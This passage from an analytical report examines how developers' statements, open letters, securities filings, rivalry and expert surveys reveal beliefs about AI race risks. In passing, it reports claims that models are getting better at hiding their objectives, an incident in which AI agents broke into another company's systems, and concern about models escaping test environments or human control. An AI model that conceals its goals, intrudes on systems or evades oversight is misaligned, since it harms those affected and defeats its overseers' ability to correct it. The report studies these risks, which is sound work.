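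Delays ordered from outside could be more useful than voluntary ones for measuring competition, because they do not depend on the developer's own view of the danger. This makes them closer to the instrumental variables that Jia and colleagues recommend. If many customers moved to OpenAI while Fable 5 was unavailable and stayed afterward, that would suggest that even a short lead is valuable in the market for AI services.

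However, the June episode is a poor experiment. It lasted 19 days and stopped sales but not research, so it could reveal little about the race to AGI. The government also restricted OpenAI's next model at around the same time, so Anthropic's main rival could not respond as it otherwise would have.

### Time for safety tests

The time a developer allows for safety tests would be a direct measure of one cost of safety. Anthropic's and OpenAI's release notes record when models went on sale, but not when testing started or finished. The time between the first outside access and public release is a rough substitute:

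| Model | First outside access | Public release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | A week before release, for METR | February 27, 2025 | 1 week |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Several weeks before April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026, as Fable 5 | More than 9 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026, for partners | October 13, 2026 | 13 days |

These figures do not show whether testing time has risen or fallen. METR evaluates models for danger, while Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was also a different release from Mythos Preview. Developers run their own tests before any outsider sees a model, and those can take longer than any of the periods in the table.

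Testing can take longer than the interval between releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could have started testing GPT-5.4 before releasing the earlier model. A shorter test is not always weaker, since the developer may have automated it or given it more staff. To infer how much safety a developer had given up for speed, an analyst would need to know each test's start and end dates, what it covered, and whether the developer had ever postponed a release because of the result.

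## Public statements, filings and conduct toward rivals

Developers and officials sometimes state beliefs that analysts would otherwise have to infer from dates and spending. For example, an executive who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% is giving a value for a quantity that race models use. But these statements also reach investors, recruits and regulators, and executives may benefit from being believed whether or not they are sincere.

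### When a statement is informative

Cheap talk is a statement whose speaker faces no penalty if it is false. It can still carry information when the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing, and in 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information it can carry. Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 100. A regulator knows only that every value is equally likely, and wants rules exactly as strict as the danger. A developer knows the true number but wants rules 10 points stricter, perhaps because they would burden its smaller competitors more.

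1. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would report 50 when the danger was 40. The regulator therefore can't take exact figures at face value.
2. The developer can credibly send at most two messages, "high" and "low". The regulator answers each with the average danger it implies.
3. The developer says "high" whenever the danger is above 30. At exactly 30 it wants a strictness of 40, and the regulator's two answers, 15 and 65, are equally far from that.

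"High" therefore means any danger level from 30 to 100. If the developer wanted rules 25 or more points too strict, it would give the same warning at every level of danger, and the regulator would learn nothing from it. A developer that wanted rules 10 points too lax would say "high" only above 70. The same warning is therefore stronger evidence of danger when it comes from a company that dislikes regulation.

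An observer learns more from a statement if people who don't believe it would lose a lot by making it. Suppose an observer thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to consider the danger serious or slight. Leaders who consider it serious would endorse an open letter that commits the company to nothing 90% of the time, and leaders who consider it slight would do so 60% of the time, for the publicity. An endorsement then raises the observer's estimate that the leaders consider the danger serious from 50% to 60%. If the letter committed the company to pause training for three months, the endorsement rates might be 50% and 5%, and an endorsement would raise the estimate to 91%.

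Legal penalties for lying have a similar effect, and private messages have no public audience to impress. The usual sources, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Source | What a false statement costs | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and posts | Some reputation | Investors, recruits and regulators are listening |
| Open letters | Little, unless the signer's employer disagrees | Drafters choose wording that people with different beliefs can sign |
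| Securities filings | Damages to investors | Companies face lawsuits for leaving risks out, seldom for exaggerating them |
| Sworn testimony | Prosecution for perjury | Opinions and memories are hard to disprove |
| Internal messages released in court | Little, but the writer expected no outside reader | Each side picks the messages that help its case, and the writer may have wanted to persuade a colleague |

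This order is only a rough guide, because an interview in which an employee contradicts the company may be better evidence than a filing its lawyers wrote.

A company's statements can also be more credible when it loses money by acting on them. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors it could lose customers over the dispute. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic objects to those uses, but not of how likely it thinks AI is to escape human control.

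### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of several competing developers published a short joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities growing faster than people can understand or control them. They write that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

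A copy of the signature page from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) lists 1,134 people, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. A count from the same evening, which Mowshowitz quotes, put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though some of those counted for Google DeepMind work elsewhere in Google. Mowshowitz noted that xAI employees were conspicuously absent.

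Many signers have real influence over how fast their companies develop AI. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; OpenAI's chief research officer; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. This makes the letter more useful for a race model than a petition from junior staff would be.

The 70 comments on the page show how much the signers disagree. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who manages operations staff at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build smarter-than-human machines without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expects AI to turn out well but thinks the chance of catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt to pace AI could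 do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have it planned than improvised in a crisis. On rivals, Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its edge, while Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China.

All of these people could sign because having the option to slow AI down has few drawbacks. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the world will ever need to slow AI down can support preparing for it, and so can someone who puts the chance at 90%. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks" could refer either to models breaking out of test environments or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity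 was deliberate, but thinks it was the right way to get so many signatures. Researchers cannot infer from the list of signatures how likely the signers think a catastrophe is.

The letter is better evidence of how the signers see the race. They agreed that competition puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage, which is the central assumption of most race models. In the earlier example of six firms, any firm that stopped alone would be worse off, so continuing to race while asking for common rules is consistent with sincere worry. This is a reply to Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who objected, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

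OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but an incumbent that saw no danger at all might do the same. Critics suspect large developers of supporting safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. One way to distinguish concern about danger from this motive is to look at which specific rules a company supports once they would bind it. According to Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

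Signing was riskier for some people than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI staff were agreeing with their employers, whereas Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the same day that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A Meta employee's public signature is therefore stronger evidence of concern than an Anthropic employee's. Almost a quarter of the first signers stayed anonymous, which suggests that many of them expected signing publicly to harm them in some way.

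It is harder to tell why roughly 96% of staff had not signed by the first evening. Some may have disagreed or found the letter too weak, and others may not have seen it. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a week before the letter, and at least one comment cites it, so the same letter might have attracted fewer names in June.

Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hoped the letter would make coordination possible by showing people in every laboratory, and in China, that the others also wanted to slow down. This could matter in the version of the race where each player prefers restraint if the other will join in. But even there, promises are not fully credible, because a player that intended to race would also promise restraint. In the earlier numerical example, that player would earn 8 if its rival held back and 4 if the rival raced.

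### Probabilities that developers have named

Several prominent developers have given numerical estimates of the risk. Some of these estimates appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and the dates and exact wording of the older ones come from the original interviews.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |
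| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization | None given |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |

The numbers are similar, but they are probabilities of different events. Amodei's 2023 figure covered misuse of AI by people and states, conflict between them, and failures of the AI itself. News reports often simplify it to the probability that AI destroys humanity. A modeler who used 25% as Amodei's estimate of the chance that a misaligned system kills everyone would overstate that chance, perhaps by a lot.

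Only Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates specify both an event and a period. Even these need converting before they can be used in a model like Gan's, which uses the risk per takeoff. If Hubinger is certain that a takeoff will happen within ten years and expects no other route to extinction, an estimate of exactly 10% is also the risk per takeoff. If he thinks a takeoff is only 50% likely in that time, the risk per takeoff is 20%. Gan's calibration stops working at 11.8%, just above the first figure and well below the second. Hubinger's estimate also allows for whatever precautions he expects people to take, whereas Gan's figure assumes full speed. Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

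Hubinger made the estimate in support of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that some people took the post for a blunder and others for calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. It is hard to see how the post would help sell shares. A technology that might end the world is presumably powerful enough to be very valuable, but Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Anthropic responded by pointing reporters to its tests and safeguards. The post is good evidence of one senior employee's beliefs, but much weaker evidence of the company's.

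Coxon gave up his job when he resigned, which makes his resignation a stronger signal than a post, but he gave no probability. Other senior people have made conditional forecasts. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Someone could hold that view and still put the overall risk at a few percent if they expected better alignment to arrive in time. Axios notes that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for deep uncertainty, so treating it as a precise input would be a mistake.

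### Warnings to investors

Two days after Hubinger's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word the end of civilization as a risk factor. The State of AI, a news site, pointed out that if the company played the danger down, a serving head of alignment science would be on record contradicting its filing. The post therefore made it riskier for Anthropic to leave the danger out.

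In its filing, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. According to Nolan, Anthropic also says that models have become better at concealing their objectives, that its ability to measure their alignment may decline, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures.

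The length of a risk section mostly reflects how cautious the company's lawyers were. Anthropic's takes up 93 of its filing's 335 pages by Ortutay's count, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's. The second-longest in that comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody expects to cause a global catastrophe.

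The warnings are also weaker evidence of what a company's leaders believe than they seem. US law lets investors sue over an important risk that a company left out of its filing, but they have little reason to sue over one that it exaggerated. A company whose leaders put the chance of extinction at 0.1% might therefore include the same sentence as one whose leaders put it at 20%. Omitting the warning would have been more revealing, because it would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits.

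Mowshowitz thinks the filing instead understates the risk. He observes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders are more worried than the document suggests. A reader who thinks the company exaggerates danger to advertise its products would conclude the opposite from the same text.

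In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Rijo reports. In another amendment eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This is better evidence than a general warning because it describes the company's own forecast and triggers additional safety requirements. But investors may welcome news that a company's research is speeding up, so the statement could attract money as well as express concern.

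The warnings do not seem to have cost Anthropic much. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, and the shares sold for $83 the next day. The price might have been higher without the warnings, but Anthropic was evidently able to disclose the danger and still sell its shares.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

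Anthropic once promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe. It replaced that promise in February 2026 and, according to the newsletter Memorandum, would now pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that a pause by Anthropic alone would not make the world safer while less careful laboratories continued. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

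A race model can show what a developer's refusal to pause alone implies. Suppose three evenly matched developers face a 30% risk of catastrophe. If one of them pauses alone, the risk falls to 25% and its chance of winning falls from one in three to one in five. Let *P* be that developer's prize for winning, *L* the value it puts on a rival's safe win, and zero the value of catastrophe.

1. Racing is worth 0.70 × (*L* + *P*/3).
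2. Pausing alone is worth 0.75 × (*L* + *P*/5).
3. Racing is better when *P* exceeds 0.6*L*. Enmity is *P*/(*L* + *P*), so this means enmity above about 0.38.
4. If all three paused and the risk fell to 10%, every one of them would be better off, whatever its enmity.

The conclusion about enmity depends on how much good the developer thinks a lone pause would do. If it expected a pause to reduce the risk only from 30% to 29%, it would refuse to pause at any enmity above about 0.10. Kaplan's explanation fits this case, since he said that a lone pause would achieve little, not that losing would be terrible. An outsider who saw only the policy could not tell whether the developer dreaded losing or expected little from a pause.

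A sceptic would call the condition convenient. Memorandum remarks that every participant in an arms race has used the same logic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, relays accusations that Anthropic weakened its safety policy without saying so plainly and lobbied against regulation that it appeared to support. However, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a June blog post in which Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower development if global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Those conditions may never hold, so Anthropic gave up little by making the offer.

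Outsiders could learn more from the policy later if Anthropic pauses under it, because a pause would show that the company believes it is ahead and considers the risk material. Without a pause, they will learn only that the company either thinks at least one condition is unmet or has broken its word.

### Who expects to win, and what

Statements about winning are usually vaguer than statements about risk. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, is more concrete than most. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 may be possible if the United States closes loopholes in its chip export controls and stops Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. It predicts that without those measures, China will be only a few months behind.

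With Gan's decisiveness of 0.075 a month, a four-month lead over a single rival gives a 57% chance of winning, a 12-month lead 71% and a 24-month lead 86%. These are not Anthropic's own probabilities. Gan's number describes companies in a takeoff, and Anthropic's paper objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The paper does show that Anthropic believes policy could make the lead several times larger or smaller.

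Anthropic is more explicit about the consequences of losing. It calls the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition, because AI could automate repression and shift the military balance. This amounts to high enmity toward developers under the party's control. But the paper counts other American laboratories as part of the democratic lead, so a single enmity figure for Anthropic would misrepresent its position.

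The same recommendations would also help Anthropic commercially by holding back competitors who sell cheaper models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which an executive told the *Financial Times* would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its willingness to lose that revenue supports the view that the recommendations are sincere, but the ban also made it harder for competitors to copy Anthropic's models and may have pleased officials in Washington.

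American officials describe the prize in stronger terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, that puts enmity at 1 or more. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was comparing expected losses, so he may believe either that misalignment is unlikely or that it is likely but less bad than defeat. Both men were defending the administration's policy, and talk of a race helps justify light regulation.

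Arbel and Tokson argue that the prize is much smaller than this. AI knowledge leaks quickly. DeepSeek, for example, matched the approach of OpenAI's first reasoning model four months after that model's release. Customers also switch easily between models. If Arbel and Tokson are right, officials who mean what they say are mistaken about the race, but a model of the officials' behavior would still need to use their mistaken value for the prize.

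### Private messages in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. The litigation exposed years of private messages, some in court exhibits and some because OpenAI published them in its defense. They contain blunter statements about winning than either side had made in public.

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. These messages suggest that enmity toward Google was part of the reason for starting OpenAI. OpenAI had no investors to impress at the time, although Altman was trying to win Musk's support.

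Musk also gave a probability in a December 2018 email, telling OpenAI's leaders that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, their chance of being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said they needed billions of dollars a year immediately. The email suggests he thought money was decisive and OpenAI was far behind. But he had argued earlier that year for attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, so he had a reason to sound pessimistic. OpenAI had its own reason for publishing the email, which made Musk look as if he had given up. Four years after the email, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google rushed to catch up.

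The messages also show that people inside one organization can have different prizes in mind, such as control of the future or personal wealth. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, warned Musk that the proposed company structure could let him become a dictator through AGI. In a private journal from the same year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was thinking, at least that day, about his own finances and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

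### Helping and harming rivals

The clearest evidence of enmity is a developer giving up money to change a rival's chance of winning. Suppose a developer gives up $300 million to lower rival B's chance by one percentage point, and rival C's chance rises by the same amount. The developer must consider a win by B at least $30 billion worse than a win by C. If the developer's own chance rose instead of C's, the sacrifice would be evidence only that it wants to win.

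When a developer helps a rival at its own expense, we can estimate an upper limit on its enmity, *e*. Suppose the developer values its own safe win at $100 billion more than a disaster, and a rival's safe win at $100 billion × (1 − *e*) more than a disaster. The rival has a one-in-three chance of winning, and sharing a safety method would make the rival's AI 3 percentage points more likely to work. Sharing would therefore lower the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $1 billion × (1 − *e*) to the developer. If sharing costs it $400 million in lost advantage, it shares only when *e* is 0.6 or less. A developer with an enmity of 1 would pay nothing to make a rival safer.

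OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the most generous promise of this kind. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Taken at face value, the promise implies very low enmity toward a careful rival. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and it has never announced that one does. The promise may have helped it recruit idealistic researchers without requiring it to give up anything at the time.

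OpenAI had a real opportunity to join forces with Anthropic in November 2023, when its board fired Altman. Sutskever testified in 2025 that directors had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, and that he had opposed it. Some directors evidently found a victory for Anthropic acceptable. The merger did not happen, Altman returned within days, and most of those directors left, so OpenAI's enmity toward Anthropic may have changed within a week.

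Cooperation since then has required less sacrifice. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Each risked some embarrassment but also learned about its own models and got credit for openness. *Wired* reported the same month that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, while still allowing access for safety tests. Both actions are consistent with a developer that wants its rival to be safe and also wants to beat it.

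Lawsuits are poor evidence of enmity because the plaintiff may profit by winning. Musk's suit against OpenAI sought enormous damages, and xAI separately accused OpenAI in September 2025 of poaching staff to obtain trade secrets. An owner who cared only about money might bring both cases. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, which its board rejected. He may have been trying to restore OpenAI's original mission, as he claimed, or to buy or hinder a competitor. His company SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic, so any hostility he feels does not extend equally to every rival.

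### Measuring enmity between states

Political scientists have long measured how well states get along, and it is tempting to use their figures for enmity. Curtis Signorino, who developed the strategic estimator for crises, proposed one common measure with Jeffrey Ritter in 1999. It compares two states' alliances, or their votes at the United Nations:

*S* = 1 − 2 × (total distance between their positions) / (largest possible distance).

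Suppose a yes vote counts as 1, an abstention as 2 and a no as 3. Over ten votes, two states take opposite sides on six, differ by one step on two and agree on two. Their total distance is 14 out of a possible 20, so *S* is −0.4 on a scale from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete agreement).

UN voting records measure general hostility, which is only one of the two sources of enmity that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. The other is the advantage that the technology gives the winner. Two rival states might each value a new fighter jet at 100 if they build it first, 95 if the other does, and 0 if there is a disaster, which gives an enmity of 0.05. For an AI that could disarm the loser, the first two values might be 100 and 10, which gives an enmity of 0.9. The states' voting records would be the same in both cases. Many UN votes also concern subjects unrelated to technology, such as decolonization.

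Decisions about AI chip exports give a modeler more direct evidence of how much a government minds each rival's progress. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups, with almost unrestricted access for 18 allies and partners, limits for most others and a near-total ban for states such as China. The groups were a rough official ranking of whose AI progress the United States minded most. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later, before companies had to comply.

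The government has backed its statements with controls on sales to China that have cost American companies billions of dollars, but it has also been willing to relax them for money. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Suppose such sales brought the government $2.5 billion and raised China's chance of winning by one percentage point. Counting only that revenue, a government that accepted the deal would value keeping China from winning at no more than $250 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter. Officials might instead have believed that the chips would not affect who won, or that selling them would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

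In November 2026, policy tightened again when a new rule began to require licenses for data centers abroad that use advanced chips to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Two months earlier, Axios had reported that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. A state can sensibly restrict China's access to computing power and also talk to it if it thinks a Chinese victory would be very bad and a catastrophe worse. The agreement to talk is weak evidence that either government is worried about a catastrophe, because it commits them to little and each may want to look responsible to other countries. Telling the other side about a serious accident would be stronger evidence, because a government would be revealing a weakness to a rival in order to make that rival safer.

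## Surveys of developers, researchers and officials

People who make public statements choose when to speak and what to leave out. Survey researchers can put the same question to many people and keep their names secret, so respondents have less reason to exaggerate for an audience. In most surveys about AI risk, respondents estimate only how likely a catastrophe is, but in a recent one they were also asked how much of that risk would be worth accepting to lead in AI.

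### A price for AI leadership

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed members of the US national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview. Of the 111, 87% had worked for the US government. This is a convenience sample, and the researchers warn that it probably overrepresents people who already think AI is an important policy issue.

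One question was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. According to the summary of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% put it at 5% or more. Another question was how high a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI.

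The second question comes close to measuring enmity. Suppose the United States can either lead in AI, with a chance *q* of catastrophe, or let a rival lead safely. At the highest acceptable *q*, the two options are equally good:

(1 − *q*) × own safe win + *q* × disaster = rival's safe win.

This makes *q* equal to enmity, which is the difference in value between the country's own safe win and its rival's, divided by the difference in value between its own safe win and disaster. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 5% has an enmity of 0.05.

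| Highest risk society should accept | Share of respondents | Implied enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% | Below 0.01 |
| 1% to under 5% | About 15% | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| 5% to under 20% | 14% | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| 20% or more | 12% | 0.2 or more |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% | – |

These values are low for a race model. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, two teams with an enmity of 0.05 take full precautions unless capability hardly matters (*µ* below 0.1). Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead implied an enmity of 1 or more. Respondents still value leadership highly in absolute terms. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, someone who accepts a 1% risk values leadership at about 100,000 lives, and someone who accepts a 20% risk values it at 2 million.

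The calculation assumes that the rival's AI would be safe. If a respondent thinks a rival's lead would carry a 4% risk, accepting a 5% risk for American leadership implies an enmity of only about 0.01. The enmity values calculated from the answers are therefore upper limits. The answers also concern the risk that respondents think society should accept, and an official who thinks the limit should be 1% may work for a government that tolerates far more.

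### Above or below the limit

Fifty-six respondents gave a usable answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk of catastrophe in a higher range than their own limit, 16% put it in the same range and 39% put it lower. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 61% judge the risk to be at or above what they find acceptable.

Only the 45% are certain to be over their limit. Respondents chose from ranges, so someone who thinks the risk is 1% but would accept 4% picks the same range twice and counts toward the 61%. The survey's text describes the limit as the highest acceptable risk, but a chart caption describes it as the risk at which pursuing leadership would be unacceptable. If respondents understood it the second way, everyone who picked the same range twice is also over the limit.

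Of the 111 respondents, 34 (31%) put the risk at or above their threshold, but in the foreword Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write that a majority did. The true share depends on the 55 people in the other half of the sample, and could be anywhere from 31%, if all of them would have put the risk below their threshold, to 80%, if none would have.

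A person who is over the limit may still put a high value on leadership. Someone who sees a 30% risk and would accept 20% and someone who sees a 2% risk and would accept 0.5% are both over the limit, but the first has 40 times the enmity of the second.

It also doesn't imply that they want the United States to stop. The estimated risk includes the risk from AI that other countries build. Suppose a respondent puts the risk at 10%, would accept 5%, and thinks American restraint would lower it only to 8% because China would continue. American leadership then adds two percentage points of risk, which is less than the 5% the respondent would accept. This may partly explain why respondents did not call for a sharp slowdown. When asked to balance speed against safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% favored safety and 29% favored speed.

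A modeler also has to choose the right survey question. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most gave a much lower chance of a catastrophe by 2050. They evidently think people could lose control of an AI without millions of deaths, so the 33% is not an estimate of catastrophe risk.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Other surveys have asked people who study or forecast AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, before most of the systems and incidents that shape opinion today. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey series, conducted the next one in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon in October 2025.

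The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of a regular survey of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) and the public. This wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress.

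In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave estimates before a summit on existential risk. They are by far the most pessimistic group and the most heavily selected, because people who think a disaster is very unlikely rarely choose a career preventing it.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyzed survey answers from 4,260 researchers, collected in June and July 2024. They did not ask for probabilities because, they argue, such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how diverse and uncertain their views are.

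| Who answered | Event | Horizon | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | 2050 | 1% to under 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
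| AI experts, if progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2050; 2100 | 1%; 2% |
| The same experts, if progress is rapid | The same | 2050; 2100 | 5%; 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2024 (O'Donovan and colleagues) | None | – | Not asked |

The events differ so much that the medians are hard to compare. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 80 times the threshold in the national security survey. If the security practitioners shared the experts' views, they should have given the smaller disaster a higher probability. They did not, so they are probably less worried than the experts, at least if progress is rapid.

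The question to the safety leaders covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause and did not mention AI. One respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

The experts' paired answers are useful because a race model requires an estimate of how risk changes with speed. But the two scenarios differ in capability as well as pace. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The rise from 2% to 10% therefore combines the danger of going faster with the danger of having a more powerful technology. Gan's model requires only the effect of speed, which is how much risk falls if developers take longer to reach the same system.

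O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while malicious use came first, at 11%. This result, their best known, need not contradict the others, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about fraud and propaganda that are already happening. The answers rank worries rather than measure probabilities, so they can't be used to set the perceived catastrophe risk in a model. They do suggest that few researchers would make extinction central to a decision about their own work.

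### Few developers, and no questions about winning

The beliefs that matter most to a model of competing companies are those of the people who run them, but none of these surveys reports those people's answers separately. Grace and colleagues invited anyone who had published in leading venues, including many industry researchers. AI Impacts says that the median answer was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 23% worked in industry or government. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some technical staff from frontier companies, but its published medians cover all its experts.

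*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers, so a survey of academics could misrepresent what developers believe. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, public release dates will become a worse guide to who is ahead.

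Interviews with 25 people cannot give a reliable average for any company, and these covered researchers rather than the executives who set budgets.

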